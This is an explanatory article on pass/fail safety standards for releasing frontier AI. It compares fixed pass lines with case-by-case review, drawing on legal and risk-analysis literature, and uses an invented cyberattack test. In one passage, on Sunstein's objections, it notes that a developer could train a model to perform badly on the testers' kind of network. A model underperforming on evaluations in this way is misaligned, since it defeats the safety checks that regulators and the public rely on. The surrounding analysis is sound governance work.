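# Pass/fail safety standards for frontier AI systems before deployment

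## What a pass/fail safety standard is

A pass/fail safety standard for frontier AI is a requirement, set in advance, that every system in a stated class must meet before its developer may release it. Frontier AI systems are general-purpose systems about as capable as the most advanced ones at the time. The only two outcomes are that the developer may deploy the system or may not. The idea comes from older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators set numerical limits on the risk a design or plant may pose.

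Once a developer has a finished model and test results, someone must decide whether to release the model. Risk managers call this a go/no-go decision. Whoever makes it accepts some risk. For example, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor will acquire a biological weapon. For now, the developer usually makes the decision, and much of the testing also takes place inside the companies that build the models, as Business Standard reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* in November 2026.

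### The six parts

A complete standard specifies six things: the class of systems it covers, the quantity testers measure, the procedure they follow, the value that separates a pass from a fail (the pass line), what happens after a fail, and which body sets and applies the standard. The table gives an invented example for cyberattacks, with numbers that are only illustrative.

| Part | Invented example |
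|---|---|
| Class covered | Every general-purpose AI system that scores within 5% of the best released system on a named set of benchmarks |
| Quantity measured | The number of simulated company networks that the system breaks into with its safeguards switched on |
| Test procedure | 500 networks that the developer has never seen, one attempt at each, with laboratory staff trying to get round the safeguards |
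| Pass line | At most 5 of the 500 |
| Consequence of failing | No release; the developer may change the system and apply again after 60 days |
| Body | A national regulator sets the standard and issues the permit; an accredited laboratory runs the test |

A system that breaks into four simulated networks passes, and one that breaks into six fails. The regulator does not consider how much good either system would do in hospitals or software firms. Both results can still be wrong. If the system that passed turns out to be good at attacking real networks that differ from the simulated ones, its result was a false pass. A false fail occurs if the other system would have harmed nobody because real companies had long ago closed the security gaps it exploited in the test.

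Fischhoff (1984) warned in *Setting Standards*, a general framework for designing safety standards, that a standard's effectiveness is sensitive to seemingly technical points of drafting, such as most of these entries. For example, the wording above specifies that the system is tested "with its safeguards switched on". Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the risk before any safeguards, from residual risk, the risk that remains after them. The regulator would learn more about inherent risk from a test with the safeguards off, and a system that passed easily under the wording above might fail that test.

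The class of systems a standard covers is especially hard to define in AI because the frontier moves. Koessler and colleagues named GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as frontier systems in 2024, and newer models have since overtaken all of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore uses a moving threshold, counting a general-purpose system as frontier if its scores across a wide range of capability benchmarks are at most a year behind the best. The number of systems that qualify changes as progress speeds up or slows down. The threshold can also miss a system that scores poorly overall but has gained a dangerous ability from specialised training data. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed threshold for model size or training computation, but its boundary can also depend on a system's tools, permissions and operating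 environment. Under that definition, a model may need separate verdicts with and without internet access.

Who sets the standard matters because a company that sets its own pass line can also move it. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes. Frontier AI developers mostly apply their own criteria, and the paper finds that they do so inconsistently enough that outsiders have trouble understanding the resulting decisions.

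### Case-by-case judgement and the forms in between

The alternative is to judge each system separately. A regulator or a company board looks at the evidence on one model, weighs its risks against its benefits, and chooses a response, such as full release, release to a few customers, delay, or more safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues list several techniques for making such choices. Cost-benefit analysis is the best known. Others score each option against several criteria or stress-test it across many possible futures. It is largely untested how well any of these techniques suits frontier AI. Developers may also present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that one system is safe enough for a stated use.

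Many arrangements fall between a strict pass line and a free judgement. Some thresholds only trigger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy of this type, an earlier version of the AI developer Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten. Under that version, Anthropic could deploy a model if its capabilities were sufficiently far below a threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the company had put the required safeguards in place. How close this comes to a pass/fail standard depends on who checks the safeguards. If an outside body must confirm that they work, the developer faces something very like a second test. Under the quoted policy, the chief executive and another company officer made the final determination on whether the model was below the threshold, and decided any questions of deployment.

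A presumption that the developer can rebut is a different arrangement. The European Union's AI Act uses one to classify models, not to decide whether they may be released. The European Commission's *Article 51* page explains that the law presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The model then counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can include arguments against the classification. Guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025 tie those arguments to the model's actual capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general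 purpose AI models* (2025). A release standard could work the same way, keeping a system that failed its test off the market unless the developer showed that the result was wrong. The threshold would still matter a great deal because it would determine who has to make the case.

A standard can also prescribe the procedure without prescribing the verdict. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, developers must estimate the risks, compare them with acceptance criteria, allow a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and report their reasons for going ahead. They may express an estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. Two developers could both comply and still reach opposite decisions about similar models, but outsiders would have records to examine and compare.

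### Risk and the three kinds of threshold

Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. SpringLex's *Article 79 Procedure at national level for dealing with AI systems* reproduces the AI Act's definition, which is the same. Some management standards also count possible gains as part of risk. Under the narrower definition, benefits are considered afterwards, when someone decides how much risk is worth accepting.

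A single number does not always capture both likelihood and severity. Suppose one system has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster that kills 100 people, and another has a 0.01% chance per year of causing one that kills 10,000. Both have an expected loss of one death a year (0.01 × 100 and 0.0001 × 10,000), but a regulator might well tolerate the first system and refuse the second. Limits on fatalities can reflect that difference. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity than a single expected value.

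A standard must also state whether it limits the whole risk from a system or only its marginal risk, meaning the risk the system adds to some baseline. AI developers have used baselines including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. If the baseline is the systems already on the market, each new system can add a little risk and still pass, while the total risk keeps rising.

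Three kinds of threshold appear in the debate, each measuring something different. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can forecast this figure before training and measure it easily, but it is a poor guide to danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that better algorithms may produce high-risk systems with less compute than people once thought necessary, while some very large models have only benign abilities. It concludes that compute is at best a first filter. Koessler and colleagues also reject compute as a condition for release. Safeguards added after training can make a model much safer without changing its training compute, so compute can help define which systems must take the test but not which of them should pass.

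A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must have set safeguards in place. One example is the ability to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. AI companies use this type most because it is easier to measure abilities than to estimate risk. A capability threshold can serve as a pass line, but harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a system, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. A standard that barred every model with a given ability would fail some systems whose safeguards keep that ability from people who would misuse it. The invented standard above is meant to avoid this by counting break-ins with the safeguards on. The Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds, which start from a list of intolerable outcomes and depend on whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario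 that leads to one of them.

A risk threshold limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry has two limits: a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Where regulators set two limits like this, operators must usually reduce any risk that falls between them as far as is reasonably practicable. Deciding what is reasonably practicable takes judgement, so the scheme is not purely pass/fail.

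A risk threshold is in principle the most natural pass line because it refers to what people care about. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, since there is little history of accidents and a general-purpose system can cause harm in very many ways. Drafters may also specify how severe the harm must be but leave its probability vague. Anthropic has shown US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, The Business Times reported in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The bill gives numbers for severity but uses the word "imminently" instead of a probability.

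Koessler and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is tolerable. Analysts then build a risk model that traces the steps from an ability to a harm. They use it to work out the level of ability at which the risk would become too high, and the safeguards that would bring it back down. In the invented example, they would start from a tolerable yearly chance of a very costly cyberattack, estimate how many attackers would use the system and how closely real networks resemble the simulated ones, and work back to a limit such as 5 in 500. Testers would still only count break-ins, but the limit would be based on the tolerable risk. Given the current state of risk estimates, however, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform but not determine where the capability line goes.

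### The word "standard" in law and in risk analysis

Lawyers and risk analysts use "standard" in nearly opposite ways. Fischhoff uses "general standard" to mean a requirement for a whole class of cases, rather than a decision on each one. Lawyers call such a requirement a rule if it is precise, and use "standard" for open terms such as "reasonable care", which a court has to apply to the facts of each case. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example of a rule and "no faster than is reasonable" as an example of a standard. A lawyer who prefers standards to rules is therefore arguing against a pass/fail standard. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, draw a similar distinction for frontier AI between specific rules and high-level principles, such as the principle that frontier AI systems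 should be safe and secure. Many of the documents that engineers call standards, such as ISO 31000 on risk management, describe a process and contain no pass line.

Korobkin treats rules and standards as two ends of a spectrum, and shows how a law can move along it without any change to its text. A speed limit is still a rule if courts occasionally excuse a driver rushing a sick friend to hospital, but it becomes a standard if they excuse fast drivers so often and unpredictably that nobody can tell in advance what is lawful. A law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" flats starts as a standard, but partly becomes a rule once courts treat a decision that one unheated flat is uninhabitable as settling the matter for every unheated flat. An AI regulator could likewise turn a rule into a standard by waiving its pass line whenever a system looked especially useful, or turn a standard into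 a rule by approving each new system because it resembled the last one.

Fischhoff held that standards are an effective way to manage a hazardous technology only if three conditions hold. A general standard must be preferable to deciding case by case. Someone must be able to justify, on normative grounds, a general safety philosophy that balances risk against other things that matter. Regulators and testers must also be able to translate that philosophy faithfully into operational terms. Whether frontier AI meets these conditions is a separate question from what a pass/fail standard looks like.

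## When a general standard is better than judging each case

Fischhoff's *Setting Standards* discusses whether to use a general standard or case-by-case judgement before it covers methods for choosing a safety policy and the details of drafting. The order matters because a regulator can carefully draft a pass line for a class of systems that it should have judged one at a time. Fischhoff also observed that people rarely develop and enforce standards in an integrated, systematic way, and that standards often fall short of their goals as a result.

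Legal scholars have studied in detail the choice between precise rules, such as a pass/fail standard, and open-ended terms that leave officials to judge each case.

### The cost of writing a rule and the cost of applying it

Louis Kaplow (1992), an economist and law professor, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that precise rules and open terms differ mainly in when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this in advance when they write a precise rule, whereas a judge interprets an open term afterwards, for one set of facts. A rule therefore usually takes more work to write and less to apply.

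Korobkin uses the speed limit to show how the work is divided between lawmakers and courts. Before setting a number, lawmakers have to consider someone driving at 75 miles per hour on a dry day, at the same speed in bad weather, at a higher speed in dry weather, and so on. After that, a court only needs to know how fast the driver was going. Lawmakers who instead require a "reasonable" speed avoid most of this work, but then every court has to collect the facts about the road and the weather and decide whether the driver's speed was reasonable.

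Lawmakers pay to draft a traffic rule only once, however many drivers it covers, so a rule is worth the expense when many similar cases arise but not when they are rare. A regulator writing a standard for cyberattacks could likewise pay for one thorough study of how closely simulated company networks resemble real ones, which nobody would repeat for every new model.

The people who have to obey the law bear costs too. Korobkin describes a manufacturer who wants to dump a by-product in a landfill near some houses. If the law allows dumping "where reasonable", the manufacturer probably has to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the price of the alternatives to predict whether the plan is legal. That is likely to cost more than learning a moderately complex rule. The exception is an open term that refers to common practice in the trade, which a manufacturer already knows. An AI regulator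 could likewise require developers to be "as careful as the rest of the industry". This would be easy to follow, but the required level of safety would be whatever the industry practised.

Kaplow added that people are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is before they act. He was comparing rules set in advance with court rulings made after the event, whereas a reviewer of AI systems would decide before release. But a developer makes many of the choices that affect safety, such as which data to leave out of training, long before it has a finished model to submit. A published pass line can influence those choices, but a reviewer's verdict can do so only if the developer guesses it correctly months ahead.

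Korobkin argues that case-by-case judgement is favoured when cases vary widely or circumstances change quickly. If cases vary widely, lawmakers would need many different rules to get them all right. To see the problem with rapid change, suppose a safety device is too expensive to be worth fitting this year but will be cheap next year. A rule that excuses manufacturers who leave it out would be right this year but wrong next year, and lawmakers would then bear the expense of changing it. A requirement to fit any safety device that is worth its cost would be right in both years.

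### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that writing a standard for frontier AI systems costs 40 units. Reviewing one system case by case costs 5 units, and reviewers' mistakes cost another 2 on average, for a total of 7 per system. Applying the standard costs only 1 unit per system, but its mistakes cost 3 because it is cruder than a reviewer's judgement, for a total of 4 per system.

The standard saves 3 units each time the regulator uses it. After 13 systems it has saved 39, which is just short of the 40 that it cost to write. It pays from the 14th system. In general, if W is the cost of writing the standard, C the full cost of reviewing one system and S the full cost of applying the standard to one system, the standard pays once the number of systems N is large enough that

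N × (C − S) > W.

The result depends heavily on how long the standard lasts. Suppose AI changes so quickly that the regulator must write a new standard, again at a cost of 40 units, after every 10 systems. Each version saves only 30 units before it becomes obsolete, so the regulator loses 10 units on every version. If the regulator has to rewrite the standard only once, the total cost is 80 units. At 3 units saved per system, the savings exceed that cost from the 27th system onward.

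The quality of the standard matters just as much. If its mistakes cost 6 per system instead of 3, applying it costs 7 per system in total, the same as a case review. There are then no savings to recover the 40, no matter how many systems arrive. The table shows the running totals.

| Systems decided | Case-by-case review | Standard as first written | Standard rewritten after every 10 systems | Standard with an error cost of 6 |
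|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 110 |
| 14 | 98 | 96 | 136 | 138 |
| 30 | 210 | 160 | 240 | 250 |

A regulator can reduce the rewriting problem by lowering the cost of each revision. In this example, a revision that lasts for 10 systems is worth making if it costs less than 30. A regulator who can change the pass line or replace the test networks without reopening the rest of the standard may well stay under that figure. That would be harder if the standard's numbers were in a statute that only a legislature could amend.

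### Over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules

The mistakes in this example come partly from the wording of the standard. A rule is over-inclusive if it forbids conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, and under-inclusive if it allows conduct that its purpose gives reason to forbid. A 65 mph speed limit is over-inclusive for a skilled driver doing 70 on an empty road and under-inclusive for someone doing 60 in thick fog. In a pass/fail standard for AI, over-inclusive wording produces false fails and under-inclusive wording produces false passes, even if the testers measure everything perfectly. Errors in the tests add to these mistakes.

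Korobkin points out that lawmakers can reduce both problems by adding detail. They could set a lower speed limit for fog, or a separate pass line for AI systems that only vetted security firms can use. Kaplow thought that critics who call rules over-inclusive or under-inclusive often overlook this, and tend to compare a simple rule with a judge who takes every circumstance into account. Rules can also be complicated, and a judge may ignore most of the facts. But every extra provision makes the rule harder to write, and lawmakers can add one only for a circumstance they have thought of. The second limit is more serious for AI, because new abilities regularly surprise the people who build the systems.

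As Fischhoff warned, small details of drafting also affect how many systems a standard gets wrong. The invented cyberattack standard allows "one attempt at each" of 500 networks and sets a limit of 5 break-ins. A system that succeeds in 0.8% of its attempts will break into 4 networks on average, so it will usually pass. But real attackers try again, and if the testers allowed ten attempts at each network, each with the same independent chance of success, the same system would break into about 39 and fail.

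The clause that lets a developer apply again after 60 days can matter as much. A system that is slightly too dangerous might have a 20% chance of passing by luck, depending on which test networks are chosen. A developer who submitted it five times without improving it would then have a 67% chance of getting it through at least once. The drafters could prevent this by requiring evidence of a real change before a second test, but someone would then have to judge whether the change was real.

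In *Problems with Rules* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein added two objections that apply to AI. A rule can stop serving its purpose when circumstances change, even if nobody breaks it. People can also follow the wording of a precise rule while defeating its purpose. A developer could train a model to do badly on the type of network that the testers use, or release a model that scores 6% below the best one, since the invented standard covers only systems within 5%. A reviewer who could look at everything would be more likely to notice either tactic.

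### The claimed benefits of a general standard

The worked example measures one benefit of rules, efficiency, which depends directly on the number of cases. Sunstein listed several other advantages of rules that don't depend on that number, and gave reasons to doubt some of them.

Equal treatment is one reason to prefer a general standard. An official who applies a fixed pass line has little room to favour a national champion or punish a company whose chief executive has annoyed the government. But a rule also treats cases alike when they differ in ways it ignores. Two systems that each break into six networks both fail, even if one developer plans to sell to a hundred vetted security firms and the other to the general public. Whether that is fair depends on which differences should count, and a regulator has to settle that before it can claim to treat developers equally. How much more consistent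 officials are when they follow rules is also an empirical question.

Predictability helps developers plan. A company that knows the test can run something like it during development, fix problems early, and tell customers when to expect a product. This benefit lasts only as long as the pass line stays the same. If a regulator moves it every few months, developers can plan little better than they could under case-by-case review. Predictability also has a drawback, because a developer who knows exactly where the line is has no reason under the standard to be any safer than it requires.

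A fixed standard may also help decision-makers resist pressure. By the time a company submits a finished model, it has spent heavily on it and may have customers waiting. Sunstein argued that rules can embolden officials in this position. An official who would struggle to defend a personal judgement against an angry company can point to the rule. The same could be true of a safety team inside a company. Lobbyists may respond by trying to influence the drafting or pressing for waivers, but drafters have an advantage over reviewers because they work before anyone knows for certain which products will fail. This advantage is weaker in a small industry, where each company may have a good idea of how its next model will do.

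A general standard also makes the result easier for the public to check. If the limit is five simulated networks, anyone can see that a system that broke into six has failed. To check a judgement, an outsider has to reconstruct how the reviewer weighed the evidence. The public can check the result only if someone independent runs the test and publishes the score. Even then, outsiders can tell only whether the system met the standard, not whether a system that breaks into five simulated networks is safe. Requiring reviewers to publish detailed reasons would provide some of the same accountability without a fixed limit.

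Sunstein also thought that people can often agree on a rule when they disagree about deeper questions. One legislator might fear that AI will end human civilisation while another worries about ordinary fraud, and both could vote for a limit of five break-ins. They would find it harder to agree on how a reviewer should weigh risks against benefits in general. But their disagreement is likely to return when the limit needs changing.

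He also warned that rules can lead officials to hide their use of discretion. Officials who think a rule gives an absurd result will look for a way round it. A regulator who wanted to approve a useful system that had narrowly failed might decide that one of the break-ins did not really count, or that the system fell outside the class. The public would then believe it had a fixed standard, while officials were in fact exercising judgement without giving reasons. An open exception with published reasons would do less damage to accountability, though not necessarily to predictability.

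### Policies built on a few striking cases

Case-by-case decisions also affect later cases, because a court that rules on one dispute often sets the law for thousands of others. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010), in *The Trouble with Cases*, argue that a single case is a poor basis for a general policy, even if the court decides that case correctly. The best speed limit, for example, suits neither the best driver nor the worst. To choose it, a policymaker has to know how the whole range of drivers behaves, which can't be learned from one trial.

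Part of the problem is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A judge who has spent weeks on one dispute may assume that future disputes will look like it. Having to decide the dispute makes this worse because it keeps the judge focused on the facts of that case.

The cases that reach the higher courts are also unusual. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a tobacco company that settles two dozen lawsuits, accepts the verdict in a dozen more, and appeals the one in which the smoker had received especially clear warnings and kept smoking after falling ill. The appeal judges see only that last case, not the lawsuits that settled or the many people who never sued.

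Schauer and Zeckhauser's main example is *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1964. A city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, had sued over a newspaper advertisement about the treatment of civil rights demonstrators. The advertisement's factual errors were mostly trivial and had probably done little or no harm to his reputation, but a jury awarded him $500,000. The Court ruled that public officials could win a libel case only by proving that the publisher knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth. That rule now covers every libel case that a US public official brings, including more typical cases in which a newspaper wrongly accuses a local official of financial misconduct. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that it may be a good rule, but they argue that the Court would almost certainly have written a different one if a typical case had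 come before it.

This argument counts against building a policy out of individual decisions, but it does not show that written standards are better. Lawmakers react to striking cases too. Many US states copied Megan's Law, which requires released sex offenders to register with the local authorities, and other statutes are also named after victims. The Brady Law on gun control is named after the press secretary who was shot in the attack on President Reagan, although gun control is mostly aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence. Schauer and Zeckhauser conclude that litigation can hardly avoid the problem, while written rules suffer from it only sometimes, though increasingly often. They do not say which form is better overall. They also admit the irony that their own evidence consists of examples that may be unrepresentative.

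For AI, the warning applies to when a standard is written as well as its form. A legislature that wrote a pass/fail standard within weeks of a widely reported cyberattack would probably design the test around that attack. Future systems might pass the test and cause harm in some other way. A reviewer who had just dealt with one alarming model could also focus too narrowly on that model's dangers when judging the next.

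An appendix to the chapter examines whether case-by-case decisions become predictable as precedents accumulate. Suppose that only one fact matters in securities fraud cases, the degree of misrepresentation, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a court has cleared a defendant at 0.64 and found another liable at 0.72, precedent settles every new case except those in between. Precedent settles less when two facts matter. It then decides a new case only if both facts are at least as bad for the defendant as in some case that an earlier defendant lost, or both are at least as favourable as in some case that an earlier defendant won.

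Schauer and Zeckhauser used a computer simulation to find out how often a new case would remain open after 100 earlier decisions. This happened in under 2% of cases with one relevant fact, over 20% with two, and almost 50% with three. With ten, precedent settled no cases in 1,000 trials. The model is deliberately simple, and real lawyers can often guess how a court will weigh the facts, so they would not contest every case that precedent leaves open.

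A reviewer of frontier AI would have to weigh many facts about a system, including its skill at hacking, its knowledge of biology, the tools it can use, the people who have access to it and the strength of its safeguards. The reviewer would have far fewer than 100 earlier decisions to work from, so case-by-case review is unlikely to become predictable through practice alone. A pass/fail standard can avoid this problem by setting a separate limit for each dangerous ability and failing any system that exceeds one. Every system then gets a definite result, but a system just below every limit will pass even if its abilities are dangerous in combination.

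### How frontier AI compares

A general standard can be worth its cost even though only a handful of companies build frontier AI systems, because the savings depend on the number of decisions and each company releases new systems often. Suppose that five developers each submit three systems a year. The standard in the worked example would then pay for itself on the 14th of that year's 15 systems, provided that it lasted that long. If it became obsolete after eight months, the regulator would have used it only ten times and would have lost money on it.

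With so few developers, a regulator can get to know each one well, which should make case-by-case review quicker and better. A rule that covers five companies may also be general in form only. If everyone knows that just one of them has a model near the pass line, setting the line amounts to deciding whether that model passes.

It is harder to say how similar the systems are. Most frontier models are large neural networks that developers train in broadly similar ways, and testers can give all of them the same set of simulated computer networks to attack. But two systems with the same score can pose very different risks. One developer may let anyone download its model, while another keeps its model on its own servers and watches for misuse. One system may only answer questions, while another can run programs and spend money.

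Drafters could divide the systems into narrower classes, each with its own standard. The systems in each class would be more alike, but there would be fewer of them. If the 15 systems a year fell evenly into three classes, and each standard cost 40 to write, each would take nearly three years to save as much as it cost. Drafters could instead keep one broad class, limit the standard to a single type of harm, and judge other harms case by case. Systems that differ in most respects may still be similar enough for a single test of whether they can break into company networks.

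Fast change is the most serious difficulty for a fixed standard. The economic argument for a standard depends on using it many times before it goes out of date. In frontier AI, a new way of giving models tools or a change in how attackers use models can make last year's test irrelevant. Case-by-case reviewers' methods also go out of date, but reviewers can take a new danger into account as soon as they notice it. A regulator with a fixed standard must amend it first, and until then has to approve systems that pass a test it no longer trusts. A standard is better suited to the more stable parts of the problem. For example, the procedure for choosing an independent laboratory will probably last longer than the list of tasks the laboratory uses.

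Lastly, one type of mistake can do far more harm than the other. A false fail delays a useful product or keeps it off the market, while for some systems a false pass might lead to a disaster. To include this in the invented figures, suppose a false pass does 1,000 units of harm and a false fail does 10. Reviewers approve one system in 1,000 that they should have stopped, and wrongly stop one in 10. Each type of mistake then does an average of 1 unit of harm per system, which gives the total of 2 in the worked example. The standard also lets through one dangerous system in 1,000, but it wrongly stops one system in five, so its mistakes do an average of 1 + 2 = 3 units of harm per system.

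On these figures, preventing one false pass is worth as much as avoiding 100 false fails, so a standard could be right even if it looked far too strict in almost every individual case. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that it is sometimes desirable to regulate the average case more strictly than it deserves, when this is the best or only way to control rare events with serious consequences. Their condition is that policymakers do not mistake the rare event for the typical one.

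The same figures show that the comparison is sensitive to small changes in the rate of false passes. If the standard lets through four dangerous systems in 1,000 instead of one, its error cost rises from 3 to 6, which erases its advantage. A regulator who saw a clean record would know very little about which rate its standard had, because the chance of no false passes after 100 releases would be about 90% at the lower rate and 67% at the higher one. Case-by-case review has the same problem, since the reviewers' rate of false passes would be no easier to measure.

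### The argument for fixed rules when cases are few

Someone who favours a fixed standard can accept most of this and still object that the worked example underestimates reviewers' mistakes, because it assumes the same error rate whatever is at stake. In practice, a company about to release a model may be racing its competitors and may stand to lose a great deal of money from a delay. Its own managers may make the decision, and if an outside body decides, the company will press it to approve. Doubtful evidence is then likely to look good enough, particularly when an open-ended judgement gives people many ways to reach the answer they want. Korobkin includes self-serving bias among the reasons why rules and open terms may work differently in practice from how a purely economic analysis would suggest.

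Suppose that, under this pressure, reviewers never stop a safe system but let through six dangerous ones in 1,000. Their mistakes now cost 6 per system, which raises the full cost of a case review from 7 to 11. If the standard still costs 4 per system, it saves 7 each time and becomes worthwhile at the sixth system instead of the 14th. It would be worth writing even if it went out of date after 10 systems. A standard may therefore be justified for only a few cases if the stakes are high and reviewers are under heavy pressure to approve systems. On this view, the standard is useful mainly because it commits people to a decision before the pressure arrives, and only secondarily because it saves administrative work.

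This reply is weak because it assumes that pressure affects only the reviewers. Companies can also lobby for a loose pass line, delay an overdue revision or ask for a waiver. If they succeed, the standard may let through as many dangerous systems as the reviewers would have, while giving the public too much confidence in it. A standard gives very little protection if a chief executive can revise the pass line just before a release, so how well it resists pressure depends on who can change it, how quickly, and whether they must do so in public.

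The reply is also a stronger argument against letting officials approve a system that has failed than against letting them block one that has passed, because commercial pressure pushes decisions towards release. A regulator could treat a fail as final and still let reviewers block a system that met the whole standard but showed some danger its drafters had not foreseen. Developers would lose some predictability, because a pass would no longer guarantee release, and a reviewer could abuse the power to block. But the regulator would no longer have to approve a system it had good reason to think dangerous just because the standard was out of date.

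## The difficulty of saying what risk is acceptable

A regulator writing a general standard must still choose how much risk to allow. Fischhoff's second condition for an effective standard was that someone could justify this choice on normative grounds. Ten years later, in *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) wrote that he thought the search for a single acceptable level was a mistake. He explained that so many people want one because it would settle the political and ethical questions once and leave an agency's technical staff to check compliance mechanically.

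### Why no single level suits every technology

Fischhoff argued that people choose between courses of action, which bring benefits as well as risks, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. A driver may take an extra risk to pass a slow car and save time. The same driver may put off a journey home until well after the bars have closed, if waiting is not too inconvenient. Neither choice reveals a fixed amount of risk that the driver finds acceptable.

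The US Environmental Protection Agency faced this problem in the 1980s, after a court case about emissions of vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical. The agency read the decision as requiring it to determine an acceptable risk for each category of polluter. It surveyed the health risks Americans face and the limits other bodies had set, and found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. Acceptability depended on factors such as how certain, severe and reversible the harm was, whether people took the risk voluntarily, whether they were compensated, and what the alternatives were.

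Many regulations limit individual risk without mentioning benefits. A typical rule might require that someone who lives at a factory's boundary for 70 years have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a particular emission. Fischhoff objected that such a rule treats a middle-aged worker who chose to live by the gate for the cheap housing and short commute the same as a child whose parents could not afford to move when the factory opened.

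The invented cyberattack standard also sets the same limit, five break-ins, for a model that speeds up medical research and one that writes advertisements. But Fischhoff's objection is strongest against a single level for all technologies, and weaker against a level for one class of technology. The drafters might have chosen five because they thought that risk was acceptable given the benefits frontier AI systems usually offer. Fischhoff would then want them to say so, because nobody can assess a trade-off that the standard doesn't state.

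### Benefits for every member of society

Fischhoff proposed a different test, under which a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses. A landfill that saves each household in a large region a little money can pass a cost-benefit test even if the people living next to it are much worse off. Defenders of this method often say that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Fischhoff replied that the winners do not have to compensate them, and that people who have often lost out before have little reason to expect to benefit later.

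Fischhoff's examples were mostly local, while some AI risks, such as an engineered pandemic, could reach everyone. Suppose that a new AI system adds one in a million to every person's yearly chance of dying, and that a reasonable person would want benefits worth $10 a year in return. One billion people use the system and gain $100 a year each. The system passes a cost-benefit test, because the total benefit is $100 billion a year and the total cost is $80 billion, but it fails Fischhoff's test for the other seven billion people, who bear the risk and gain nothing.

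The users could afford to compensate everyone else, since their net gain is $90 billion and paying each non-user $10 would cost $70 billion. Fischhoff thought that an agency could collect such payments from the technology's operators and distribute them to the people at risk, but no agency could do this for most of the world's population. The system might still pass if non-users gained indirectly, for instance through cheaper medicines. Fischhoff allowed for such benefits, and suggested that people might accept a vague chance of a very small risk in return for a vague chance of a very small benefit.

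Those benefits are hard to estimate. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo on an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) expect advanced AI to help with lifesaving medical research but see no good way to predict how likely a specific system is to help cure cancer. The risks are no easier to estimate. Fischhoff suggested that a standard could state how confident regulators must be that the benefits outweigh the risks, such as 95%. If the added risk in the example could be between one in a million and one in 10,000, the fair compensation might be between $10 and $1,000 a year. Regulators could not then be confident that the benefits outweighed the risks even for users.

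A rule that protects everyone also seems to give everyone a veto. Fischhoff avoided the veto by asking what people with reasonable attitudes to risk would accept. He would exclude, for example, someone who risks malnutrition to avoid tiny traces of pesticide. He would also ignore any extra compensation people might demand if they knew a project depended on their consent. These compromises help less with AI, where people disagree about facts as much as values. Two people with the same attitude to risk will reach opposite conclusions if one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and the other at one in a million.

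Future generations raise a further problem. Fischhoff's test, as he acknowledged, considers only what each person stands to gain or lose. He suggested that analysts could include future individuals. He expected that in many but not all cases, both costs and benefits would be negligible in the distant future. Human extinction would be an exception.

Fischhoff's test is therefore unlikely to settle whether a frontier AI system is acceptable, but he did not intend it to replace politics. A technology that failed would be presumed unacceptable, and its owners would have to offer the people left worse off a better deal or justify an exception. He also suggested starting the analysis with the people who bear the greatest risk or receive the least benefit. Instead of calculating the effects on eight billion people, a regulator setting a limit on cyberattacks could start with small hospitals that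 run old software and make little use of AI, and ask whether the limit was defensible from their point of view.

### Three ways of choosing a level

In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 guide for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues compared three broad methods of deciding what risk to accept. They rated each method on seven objectives, including logical soundness, practicality and political acceptability, and concluded that none was infallible.

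The first method, professional judgement, leaves the decision to technical experts. An experienced security engineer may notice dangers that formal procedures would miss. But even the best experts may not fully understand a new and complex hazard, and skill in measuring a risk does not give them special authority to decide whether other people should bear it. Fischhoff later added that professionals often disagree about what the public wants. They may report what they would want in the public's place, or what they would like the public to want.

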